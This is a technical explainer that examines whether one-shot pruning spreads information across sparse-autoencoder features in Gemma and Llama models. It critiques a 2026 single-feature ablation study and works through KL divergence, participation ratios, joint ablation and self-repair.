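# Ablating individual features in pruned and dense language models: does compression spread information across features?

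## What does it mean to remove one feature from a pruned model?

Pruning compresses a trained neural network by setting some of its weights, the numbers learned in training, to zero. The network then needs less memory and, on suitable hardware, runs faster. Language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, are often pruned because they are large.

It is easy to measure how well a pruned model predicts, but harder to find out what pruning did to the information inside it. One approach is ablation, which means removing one piece of what the model has computed, letting the rest of the computation run, and measuring how much the prediction changes. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) did this to dense models (the originals, with all their weights) and to pruned ones. Removing a single piece had less effect after pruning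 in two of Google's Gemma models and slightly more in one of Meta's Llama models. They suggested that pruning makes a model distribute information over more "features". To judge that suggestion, we need to know what a feature is and what happens when one is removed.

### Inside a language model

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. In Gemma 3 1B, a small model with about a billion weights, the vector has 1,152 entries. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its own output to it. The running total is called the residual stream. The Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, describes the end of the stream as the sum of what the components have added. The vector's value at one layer for one token is called an activation.

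After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Perplexity measures how well the model's probabilities fit real text. To calculate it, researchers use text that was not used in training, average the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and exponentiate the average. A perplexity of 6 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

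### Two rules for choosing weights

One-shot pruning sets selected weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, with no retraining. The methods differ in how they score each weight. Magnitude pruning scores the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$ in a layer, by its absolute value $|W_{ij}|$ and removes the weights with the smallest scores first.

That is a sensible rule if the inputs are all of similar size, and in large language models they are not. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, start from an earlier finding that, in models above roughly six billion parameters, a few coordinates of the internal vector reach about 100 times the typical value. A small weight on one of those inputs can matter more than a large weight on a quiet one. Their method, Wanda, therefore scores each weight by

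$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2,$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the norm of input $j$: the square root of its summed squares over a sample of calibration text.

Suppose that one output adds up four weighted inputs, and that half of the weights have to go.

| Input | Weight | Typical size of the input | Magnitude score | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
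| 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Magnitude pruning removes weights 3 and 4. Wanda removes weights 2 and 4. If every input takes its typical size, the full row gives −0.8 + 0.3 + 3.0 + 0.4 = 2.9. The row that magnitude pruning leaves behind gives −0.5, while Wanda's gives 2.2. (The norm over a sample grows with the number of tokens, but by the same factor for every input, so typical sizes produce the same ranking.)

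The rules also differ in which weights they compare. Wanda compares weights only within a row, so each output loses the same share of its connections. Magnitude pruning usually compares them across a layer or the whole network, so one output can lose nearly all its connections while another loses few. Sun and colleagues tested both methods on LLaMA-7B, an early Llama model, at a weight sparsity (the share of weights set to zero) of 50%. The dense model had a perplexity of 5.68. Wanda raised it to 7.26 and magnitude pruning to 17.29, or 13.41 when magnitude pruning also compared weights row by row. Retraining all the surviving weights of the Wanda model lowered its perplexity to 5.98. A one-shot pruned model is therefore usually somewhat damaged, and the extent of the damage depends a good deal on the scoring rule.

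### Why single neurons are poor units

A neuron, meaning one coordinate of one of a model's internal vectors, seldom has a single function, which makes it a poor unit to remove even though it is the obvious choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Switching off that neuron changes how the model handles all four of these unrelated things.

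*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent far more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, with some interference between them. This arrangement, called superposition, is useful when each property is rarely present, because two rare properties seldom occur together and interfere. One of the paper's toy networks had two dimensions in which to represent five properties. It stored only the two most important properties when all five were often present, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

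*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example that can be checked by hand. It places three colours in two dimensions: red at $(1, 0)$, green at $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue at $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Neither coordinate corresponds to a single colour. Setting the first coordinate to zero removes red, but it also shifts green and blue so that they point in exactly opposite directions. The representation is also ambiguous, because a dark red (one third red only) and a salmon pink (full red with two thirds each of green and blue) both land on the point $(\tfrac13, 0)$. If at most two of the three colours may be present at a time, every point corresponds to only one mixture, but salmon and white can no longer be represented.

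The case against single coordinates is even stronger in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole stream and undid the rotation in the weights that follow, the model would behave identically with different coordinates. Nothing therefore makes a property align with any single coordinate.

### The sparse autoencoder

If the useful directions are not the coordinates, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network, can be trained to find them. It rewrites an activation of the language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary. The assumption that only a few directions are active at once serves the same purpose as the two-colour limit above.

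Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use a version called TopK, and so do Borobia and colleagues. Call the activation $a$. The SAE first encodes it: a matrix multiplication gives one number for each direction in the dictionary. It keeps the $k$ largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero. The numbers that remain are the feature activations $f_i$. Then it decodes, multiplying each $f_i$ by the matching direction $d_i$ and adding everything up with a constant vector $b$:

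$$\hat a = b + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

For Gemma 3 1B, Borobia and colleagues had a dictionary of 9,216 directions and kept 64 of them on each token.

A feature is one of these directions together with its activation on a given token. People assign it a meaning afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active. Features depend on the SAE as well as the model, so another SAE trained on the same model may produce a different dictionary, for instance one that splits a single feature into several.

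The copy $\hat a$ is never perfect, and the difference, $e = a - \hat a$, is called the reconstruction error. Researchers usually report its size as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the variance of the activations, so 0 means a perfect copy and 1 means a copy no better than the average activation. Even a modest error can worsen the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced one of GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

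### Taking the feature out

To ablate a single feature, we first run the model on a prompt and store its prediction for the next token. We then run it again, stop at the chosen layer, and pass the activation $a$ through the SAE to get the feature activations. We set the one of interest, $f_i$, to zero, put a modified vector back into the residual stream, and run the remaining layers. Finally, we compare the new prediction with the stored one, repeat this over many prompts, and average the results.

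The phrase "a modified vector" covers two different procedures.

(a) The experimenter decodes the remaining features and replaces the whole activation with the result, so the later layers receive $\hat a - f_i d_i$. Borobia and colleagues describe this form.

(b) The experimenter subtracts only the one feature's contribution, $f_i d_i$, from the original activation $a$, so the later layers receive $a - f_i d_i$. This form follows from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which writes an activation as the sum of its features' contributions, a constant and an error term, and keeps the error as part of the model's computation.

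For example, suppose the activation is $(2.0, 1.0)$ and the SAE reconstructs it as $(1.8, 0.7)$, with $b$ at zero. The first feature has activation 1.8 along the first axis, and the second has activation 0.7 along the second axis. The reconstruction error is $(0.2, 0.3)$. Ablating the first feature leaves $(0, 0.7)$ in form (a) and $(0.2, 1.0)$ in form (b). The two results differ by the reconstruction error, whichever feature is ablated.

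Zero is only one of the values that can replace a feature's activation. Marks and colleagues set a feature to zero when they have a single input, but when they have a pair of contrasting inputs, they give it the value it takes on the other input. Zero is a fairly natural value for an SAE feature, since most features are at zero on most tokens.

Studies also differ in where they measure the effect. Gao and colleagues ablate a feature at one token and track the logits at that token and later ones, while Borobia and colleagues examine the prediction at the final token of the prompt.

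### Measuring how far the prediction moves

The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If $p(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$ before the ablation and $q(v)$ the probability after it, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. Unlike perplexity, it does not depend on which token actually came next, so an ablation that improved the prediction would still give a positive value.

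For small changes the formula takes a simpler shape. Suppose that the ablation adds $\delta_v$ to the logit of each token $v$. The new probabilities are $q(v) = p(v)e^{\delta_v}/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\delta}$ under $p$ and makes them sum to one. Putting this into the definition gives $\mathrm{KL} = \ln Z - \mathbb{E}_p[\delta]$, with $\mathbb{E}_p$ for the average under $p$. Expanding $\ln Z$ for small $\delta$ gives $\mathbb{E}_p[\delta] + \tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta)$ plus smaller terms, and the averages cancel:

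$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta).$$

The KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by the model's predicted probability. A variance makes sense here because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Gao and colleagues subtract the median logit change from their ablation results for the same reason.

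The weighting by $p$ makes a noticeable difference. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens and an ablation raises the first logit by 0.4. If the model originally assigned each token 50%, the approximation and the exact formula both give 0.020 nats to three decimals. If it originally assigned the first token 90%, the same logit change produces only about 0.006 nats. The approximation fails for large changes. In the 50% case, it gives 2.0 nats for a rise of 4, but the true value is 1.3.

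The procedure is run on a dense model and on the same model after pruning. In the second run, the activation, the later layers and the reference prediction $p$ all come from the pruned model. The KL divergence therefore measures only the change that ablation adds to the effects of pruning, and it can be small even when the pruned model has very high perplexity. The SAE can be trained on the pruned model's activations or carried over from the dense model. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) found that carrying it over works with only a slight loss in performance.

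If removing a feature causes a smaller divergence in the pruned model than in the dense model, the information may have spread across features. Several features may each carry part of what one carried in the dense model, so removing any one of them changes the output less. But the divergence could also be smaller because the feature became weaker and no other feature took over its part. Since the divergence is measured only at the output, it doesn't by itself show whether information has spread inside the model.

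## Do single-feature removals do less damage in pruned models?

Removing a single feature did less damage after pruning in two of the three models that anyone seems to have tested. Borobia and colleagues reported this in March 2026, as a side observation in a study of which features survive pruning. They call their study the first systematic one of how pruning reshapes a model's features, although Gupte and colleagues had compared SAEs for original and pruned models in July 2025. Borobia and colleagues ablated features to answer the last of their five research questions, whether the features that survive pruning are also the ones that matter most to the model's predictions. The smaller effect in the pruned Gemma models appears in neither the abstract nor the list of conclusions.

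### The models and their dictionaries

Borobia and colleagues pruned Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B in one shot, with magnitude pruning and Wanda, at several levels of weight sparsity. For each dense model and each pruned version, they trained three to five new TopK SAEs, from different random starting points, on the residual stream about halfway through the model. Each SAE kept 64 features per token, and its dictionary had eight times as many directions as the activation vector has entries.

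| Model | Layer | Features in the dictionary | SAE training steps | Pruned versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 12 | 9,216 | 20,000 | Magnitude and Wanda at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 18,432 | 20,000 | Magnitude and Wanda at 30 and 50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 16,384 | 12,000 | Wanda at 30 and 50%, magnitude at 50% |

A new SAE learns its own dictionary, so the dense model's features have no predefined matches in the pruned model. Borobia and colleagues matched features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. They call a feature robust if it has a close counterpart in the other dictionary and fragile if it has none.

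Borobia and colleagues' main result is that rare features survive pruning better than frequent ones. The rank correlation between a feature's firing rate (the share of tokens on which it is active) and its survival was −1.0 in 11 of the 17 pruned versions, and −0.8 or stronger in 15. Wanda preserved up to 3.7 times as many features as magnitude pruning at the same weight sparsity. A simple statistical model with firing rate and weight sparsity as inputs predicted fairly well which features would survive. They conclude that pruning is a kind of selection that destroys generic features and keeps specialised ones. However, close matches were scarce throughout (2–4% of features).

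### Removing 200 features, one at a time

If a pruned model still predicts reasonably well, the features that survived pruning are presumably the ones its predictions depend on most. To test this, Borobia and colleagues ablated the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features one by one, both in each dense model and in the version that Wanda had pruned to 30% weight sparsity. They measured the KL divergence of the prediction at the last token on 64 prompts of 256 tokens each, which gives 12,800 combinations of feature and prompt for each version of each model.

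| Model | Features removed | Mean KL, dense (nats) | Mean KL, pruned (nats) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Robust | 0.695 | 0.268 | −61% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Fragile | 0.696 | 0.266 | −62% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Robust | 0.907 | 0.684 | −25% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fragile | 0.896 | 0.686 | −23% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Robust | 0.497 | 0.565 | +14% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Fragile | 0.498 | 0.566 | +14% |

If a model is certain of the next token, an ablation that cuts that token's probability from 100% to 50% produces a divergence of 0.69 nats, about the average for the dense Gemma 3. Cutting it only to 76% produces 0.27 nats, about the average for the pruned Gemma 3. Pruning therefore reduces the average divergence substantially in Gemma 3, while in Llama it increases it slightly.

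The dense and pruned models have separate dictionaries, so each row compares averages over two different sets of features rather than tracking individual features from the dense model to the pruned one. Fragile features couldn't be tracked anyway, since by definition they have no close counterpart in the pruned model.

The expectation about important features was wrong. The effects of removing robust and fragile features differ by at most 1.2%, in the dense Gemma 2, and by 0.2% or less in four of the six comparisons. Borobia and colleagues infer that a feature whose direction survives pruning is not necessarily more important to the model than one whose direction disappears. They suggest that frequent features may do generic work that the surviving weights can carry out in another configuration, even after the original direction disappears.

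This may be right, but such close agreement is odd. Borobia and colleagues chose the two groups to differ as much as possible in how well their features matched, yet the groups' average effects in Gemma 3 differ by only 0.001 nats. One would expect a larger difference if the averages mostly reflected what the individual features do. The averages could also be this close if much of the measured divergence were the same whichever feature one removed.

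The effects are also surprisingly large. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives a 17% rise in perplexity as an example of how much a single feature can matter in GPT-2, which is only about 0.16 nats of extra prediction error per token. The average effect of removing a feature from the March study's dense models is three to six times as large. The comparison is rough because the measures differ (Delisle and Tan compare the same SAE before and after ablation, and average over many tokens), but the gap is wide enough to need an explanation.

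### Distribution in Gemma, compensation in Llama

Borobia and colleagues discuss the difference between dense and pruned models in three sentences. The first reports the averages for the robust features, though those for the fragile features would have served equally well. They then suggest that pruning makes the Gemma models "distribute information more broadly across features", so that losing any one feature does less harm. For Llama, they say the slight increase "may reflect a different compensatory strategy". They do not say what that strategy might be, and they propose no test of either idea.

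The suggestion about Gemma is a reasonable hypothesis, but the explanation for Llama is hard to assess. If a smaller effect means that information has spread and a larger effect means that the model has compensated in some other way, almost no result of this experiment could have counted against the general idea that pruned models reorganise their information.

Words like "forces" and "compensatory" also suggest more adaptation than one-shot pruning allows. The model was not retrained, so it could not learn a new way to store information. Pruning could still change how information is distributed, because removing some weights changes the input to later ones, but this would be a side effect of the damage. Borobia and colleagues acknowledge that retraining after pruning might give different results, since the model could then reorganise its representations.

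Every SAE in the study kept exactly 64 features per token, for both dense and pruned models, so spreading information "more broadly" could not mean activating more features per token. It could mean that those 64 features contribute more evenly, or that the model uses a wider range of features from one token to the next. The study did not directly measure either.

Elsewhere in the discussion, Borobia and colleagues note that SAEs reconstruct the activations of Gemma 3 more accurately as weight sparsity increases. They suggest that pruning may remove redundant capacity and concentrate the activations in fewer dimensions. This is compatible with the suggestion that pruning spreads information across features, because an SAE's dictionary holds many more directions than the space has dimensions, and many features can overlap in a small subspace. Still, the concentration of activations alone would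 give little reason to expect information to spread out.

### One pruning level, one layer, 64 prompts

Borobia and colleagues ran the ablations only at 30% weight sparsity, although they also had SAEs for Wanda models at 50% in all three families and at 20, 40 and 60% for Gemma 3. Testing several levels would have been much more informative. If pruning spreads information, the effect of removing a feature should change in an orderly way as more weights are removed. If the damage fell at 30% but not at 40%, the fall would look like noise or a peculiarity of one set of SAEs. Ablating features in the magnitude-pruned models could also have tested whether the change depends on how many weights are missing or on how badly pruning damaged the model.

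The ablations also use only one layer per model, roughly in the middle, so the effect of single-feature ablation near the beginning or end of a pruned model is unknown. Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs at layers 6 and 18 of Gemma 3 as well, but they did not ablate features there, and two of the training runs at layer 18 failed because the activations became too large for the number format.

The table of results has no confidence intervals, and the large number of ablations does less to reduce sampling error than it seems to. All 200 features share the same 64 prompts, so an unusual set of prompts would shift every average together. If, for illustration, the divergence varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, an average over 64 prompts would have a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{64} \approx 0.06$. The difference between two such averages from separate sets of prompts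 would have a standard error of about 0.09. Llama's rise of 0.068 would then be less than one standard error, Gemma 2's fall of 0.223 about two and a half, and Gemma 3's fall of 0.427 almost five. Running the same prompts through both versions of a model would normally make the comparison more precise. On these assumptions, the Gemma 3 result is unlikely to be due to chance, while the Llama result is consistent with no change.

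Three models are also too few to establish a pattern. With two possible directions of change, at least two of any three models must agree. The two that agree come from the same developer and share much of their design, so the result is better described as a decrease in one model family and a slight increase in another. The SAEs were also trained for different lengths of time, 12,000 steps for Llama and 20,000 for Gemma, which makes the two families harder to compare. All three models are small, with one or two billion parameters.

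The most important omission for the question of spreading is joint ablation, which removes several features at once. If several features now share the information that one used to carry, removing them together should do much more damage than removing any one of them, but it should have little effect if that information has become less important to the prediction.

### Later work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the single-feature comparison or a reply to it. The closest test is in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026). They removed groups of ten features from four models, before and after pruning to 50% weight sparsity. Unlike Borobia and colleagues, they didn't train new SAEs for the pruned models, but reused the ones made for the dense models.

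The removals were scored in two ways. Spurious correlation removal measures whether removing the features for an irrelevant property, such as a person's gender, stops a classifier from using it to predict another property, such as profession. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether removing the features for one class harms recognition of that class without affecting the others. On both metrics, a higher score means the removal had more of its intended effect.

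Averaged over the layers of Gemma 2 2B, the score for spurious correlations fell from 0.284 in the dense model to 0.250 after Wanda and 0.182 after magnitude pruning. The score for targeted perturbation fell from 0.045 to 0.033 and 0.013, respectively. Both scores also fell in Gemma 2 9B. In Mistral 7B, from another developer, Wanda raised the spurious correlation score slightly, from 0.363 to 0.381, and lowered the targeted perturbation score from 0.050 to 0.046.

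As in the March study, removing features achieves less in pruned Gemma models, and the picture is less clear outside that family. Gupte and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the dictionary rather than to spreading. Pruning shifts the model's activations, so a dictionary made for the dense model no longer fits them, and the ten features it identifies are no longer quite the right ones to remove. Spreading would also lower the scores, because ten features would then hold less of the relevant information. The scores measure classification, whereas the March study measured next-token predictions. The results do raise a concern about the choice of layer, because pruning affected the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B (9 to 17) considerably more than the early or late ones, and Borobia and colleagues ran their ablations in the middle.

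The survival results have fared better than the ablation results. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, used one fixed SAE per model and correlated each feature's activations before and after compression on the same tokens, which avoids matching two dictionaries. Most of the work concerns quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, but Duan also tested lightly pruned versions of Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. In both, frequent features were damaged more than rare ones. In Gemma 2 2B, magnitude pruning at 16% weight sparsity left only 39% of active features with a correlation above 0.9, but just 0.2% fell below 0.5, so most features were degraded but not lost. Duan ran no ablations and proposes testing next whether such changes alter the effect of interventions.

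## What should ablation show if pruning spreads information?

Spreading is only one of several changes that would make removing a single feature less harmful. Suppose that one feature in the dense model adds 3 to the logit of the right token, so removing it lowers that logit by 3, but after pruning, removing a single feature lowers the logit by less. Spreading could explain the smaller drop, but so could the other changes.

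Spreading means several features each carry part of the information. After pruning, three features might each add 1 to a logit. Removing one would then lower the logit by 1, and removing all three would lower it by 3.

Redundancy means that several features each carry enough of the information that removing any one does no harm. Suppose three features each carry the full signal, with a value of 3, and a later layer adds them up but contributes at most 3 to the logit. The sum is 9 with all three features, 6 after one is removed and 3 after two, so the logit stays the same until the third is removed.

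Self-repair means that a later part of the model compensates for the ablated feature. Suppose one feature still carries all the information and adds 3 to the logit. When the experimenter ablates it, a later component adds 2, so the logit falls by only 1. If the experimenter blocks the repair by holding that component at its original output, the logit falls by 3.

When a path is weakened, the feature itself matters less. Pruning has removed some of the weights that connect it to the output, so it now adds only 1.5. Nothing else makes up the difference, so the token has already lost half its support before any feature is ablated.

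| Arrangement | Support before ablation | Loss from removing one feature | Sum of single losses | Loss from removing all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature carries everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Three features share it | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Three full copies, capped at 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| One feature, later repair | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 (3 with the repair blocked) |
| One feature, path weakened by half | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

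A small single-feature effect rules out only one of these five arrangements, the one in which nothing has changed from the dense model.

The suggestion that information is distributed "more broadly" must therefore be made more specific to be testable. It should mean that, on a given prompt, more features affect the prediction in the pruned model than in the dense one, each has a smaller effect, and removing all of them together does about as much damage as removing the corresponding features does in the dense model. Borobia and colleagues tested only whether individual features had smaller effects.

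Real models won't match the table's cases so neatly. A signal could be both shared between two features and partly repaired, and the dense model may already have shared it. The slight rise in Llama could mean that pruning did the reverse, by concentrating a shared signal, destroying spare copies or disabling a repair.

Small effects from ablating single features don't establish that information is distributed, though work outside pruning also draws this inference. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that suppressing any one of eight selected SAE features in an image classifier never changed the predicted class, and concludes that the evidence remains distributed across several features and parts of the image. That may be true, but the result fits every row of the table, since a correct class that leads by 4 logits stays ahead even after losing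 a feature that contributed 3 to its lead.

Ablating SAE features jointly is practical. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports ablating sets of features involved in tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. On one task, removing nine features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine random features with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. The random sets control for the damage that removing any nine active features might do. To tell sharing from redundancy, one would compare the joint effect with the effects of removing each feature alone, preferably measured in logits.

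### KL divergence grows with the square

Borobia and colleagues measured effects as KL divergence, and in this measure the single effects of shared features no longer add up to the joint effect. Since the KL divergence for small changes is about half the variance of the logit changes, halving every logit change divides it by four. If $m$ features contribute equal shares of a logit change $\delta$, removing one of them gives

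$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{single}} \approx \tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_p\!\left(\frac{\delta}{m}\right) = \frac{1}{m^2}\cdot\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta) \approx \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{joint}}}{m^2}.$$

The $m$ single effects then add up to only $1/m$ of the joint effect.

If the model gives the right token a probability of 50%, removing one of the three features that add 1 logit each produces a divergence of 0.12 nats, so the single effects sum to 0.36 nats. Removing all three together produces 0.86 nats, more than twice that sum, although there are no spare copies and each feature just adds its own share. The joint effect is seven times a single one, not nine times as the approximation would give, because the change is too large for the approximation to hold.

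A joint KL divergence above the sum of the single ones therefore does not prove redundancy. For two features that change the logits by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ and whose effects add up, the joint variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta_1+\delta_2) = \mathrm{Var}_p(\delta_1) + \mathrm{Var}_p(\delta_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(\delta_1,\delta_2).$$

The last term is positive when both features push the same tokens up or down, as features sharing a signal should. It is about zero when they affect unrelated tokens. When they oppose each other, it is negative, and the joint effect can be smaller than the sum. Logit changes avoid this problem because contributions that add up in the model also add up in the measurement.

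Squaring also makes the March result look larger. The average divergence in Gemma 3 fell by 61%, but its square root, a better guide to the size of the logit changes, fell by only 38%. The square root fell by 13% in Gemma 2 and rose by 7% in Llama. These conversions are rough because the effects are large and the averages mix many prompts. Still, if one feature's role in Gemma 3 had been split equally between two, the divergence should have fallen by about 75%, so even if spreading explains the whole 61% fall, it need not have been extensive.

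### Counting the features that matter

The first part of the spreading claim concerns how many features affect a prediction. Simply counting every feature with an effect would give a feature worth 0.01 logits the same weight as one worth 3. The participation ratio avoids this. If removing feature $i$ changes the right token's logit by $e_i$, ignoring the sign, it is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i e_i\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}.$$

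A single feature with an effect of 3 gives $9/9 = 1$. Three features with effects of 1 give $9/3 = 3$. Uneven effects of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 give $9/4.5 = 2$, the same as two features with equal effects. Multiplying every effect by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so if pruning weakens all paths equally, only the single effects shrink. If pruning spreads information, the ratio should rise.

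The ratio is best calculated from logit changes rather than KL divergences, which are roughly squared effects and so give the largest features too much weight. For effects of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, squaring before applying the formula lowers the ratio from 2 to about 1.3.

A ratio calculated for each prompt measures how many features contribute to a single prediction. Averaging each feature's effect over many prompts before calculating the ratio gives the number of features that matter across the whole sample, even if only one of them matters on each prompt. Pruning could raise either number without raising the other.

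Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, calculated the averaged version of the ratio for layer 12 of dense Gemma 2 2B, the same model and layer that Borobia and colleagues used. Over 200 prompts it was about 280, and it hardly changed as the dictionary grew from 16,384 features to about a million. This is a useful starting point for comparison with pruned models, but Sarkar and Deka estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing each feature. Their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the effects of swapping in activations from another input, but only 0.36 with the effects of setting features to zero, so a study that uses zero ablation would have to measure the effects directly.

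The participation ratio fails when features are full copies of each other. Ablating any one of them then has zero effect, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. In practice the effects would be tiny and noisy, and the ratio would reflect the noise. Self-repair can also distort the ratio. Suppose two features have effects of 3 and 1, which gives a ratio of 1.6. If a later component repairs most of the loss from ablating the larger feature, so that its measured effect is also 1, the ratio rises to 2 even though no information has spread.

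Finally, the ratio depends on the dictionary. If a new SAE splits one feature with an effect of 3 into two with effects of 1.5, the ratio doubles without any change in the language model. When Sarkar and Deka enlarged their dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the number of features above a fixed threshold fell from 328 to 171. They suggest that some features had split into parts too weak to pass the threshold, though they could only test this indirectly.

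### Could one-shot pruning spread anything?

The main argument against spreading is that the pruned model is not retrained, so nothing trains several features to perform one function together or adjusts the later layers to use all of them.

Deleting weights can, in a sense, spread a signal by changing the direction that carries it. Suppose a layer writes a signal of size 1 along the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, and pruning removes the weight that produces the second coordinate. The layer now writes $(0.8, 0)$. The signal's component along the original direction has shrunk to $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The remaining component, of size 0.48, is perpendicular to that direction and may overlap with another feature.

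Even so, the *support* for the right token may not have spread. A later layer that responds to the original direction now receives 0.64 instead of 1, so the deletion has weakened that path. The remainder helps only if the later weights happen to turn it into support for the same token, which they haven't been trained to do.

Training a new SAE on the pruned model makes sharing even less likely, because the SAE can learn $(1, 0)$ as a single feature that carries the whole altered signal. The signal would occupy several features only if it broke into parts that vary separately from token to token. This could happen if two neurons wrote along the same direction before pruning, pruning changed their output directions differently, and their relative activations varied with the text. The SAE might then need a feature for each neuron, and each feature would carry part of the signal when both neurons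 were active. This is probably the strongest case for spreading without retraining, but nobody appears to have shown that it is common.

The pruning rule itself seems to favour concentration. Wanda removes the smallest typical contributions to each output. In the earlier example, the four inputs made contributions of size 0.8, 0.3, 3.0 and 0.4, for a participation ratio of 2.0. Wanda kept only the 0.8 and the 3.0, and the ratio fell to 1.5. These are inputs to one output, not SAE features, and features may behave differently. Still, removing small contributors seems unlikely by itself to make a computation rely on more contributors.

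The number of features active on each token is more direct evidence on whether pruning spreads information. Borobia and colleagues measured it with Google's published SAEs for the dense Gemma models, which let the number vary, unlike their own SAEs, which always keep 64. In Gemma 2, the average was 89.4 before pruning, 93.1 after Wanda at 30% weight sparsity and 111.9 at 50%. These increases look a little like spreading, but magnitude pruning at 30% lowered the average to 52.9. In Gemma 3, where the ablation effect fell most, Wanda at 30% lowered it from 11.4 to 10.4. Active features therefore did not generally increase, though this is weak evidence because an active feature need not affect the prediction.

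Weakened paths are a more plausible explanation, at least for Gemma 3. Wanda pruning at 30% raised that model's perplexity from 64 to 822, so it must have damaged much of the computation between input and output. Perplexity rose by a little under 20% in both Gemma 2 and Llama, but the ablation effect fell in one and rose in the other, so general damage cannot be the only thing that determines the size of the effect.

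### Self-repair in dense models

Self-repair also happens without retraining, during a single run of the model. Most of the evidence is about whole layers or attention heads, which are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found an early example in GPT-2 small. They studied sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and stop just as John is handing something over, so the next word should be "Mary". On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong one's. Three heads, which they called name movers, copied the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with averages over sentences with unrelated names, to remove the name-specific information. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues called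 the eight most influential of these backup name movers.

The joint ablation failed to show how important the name movers were because it left the backups in place. Choosing the right set to remove can be difficult. Wang and colleagues also removed sets of heads from both the full model and the circuit that they believed performed the task. When they removed random sets or natural groups of heads, the model and the circuit performed similarly, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But when they searched for the sets that would make the two differ most, they found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference. A joint ablation of SAE features could miss spare copies in the same way if researchers chose the features only because they looked related.

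Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 had acquired its backups through dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They removed attention layers one at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays. After a removal, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which process each token separately, had been lowering the answer's logit and now lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the compensation explained 92% of the variance in how later layers' contributions changed.

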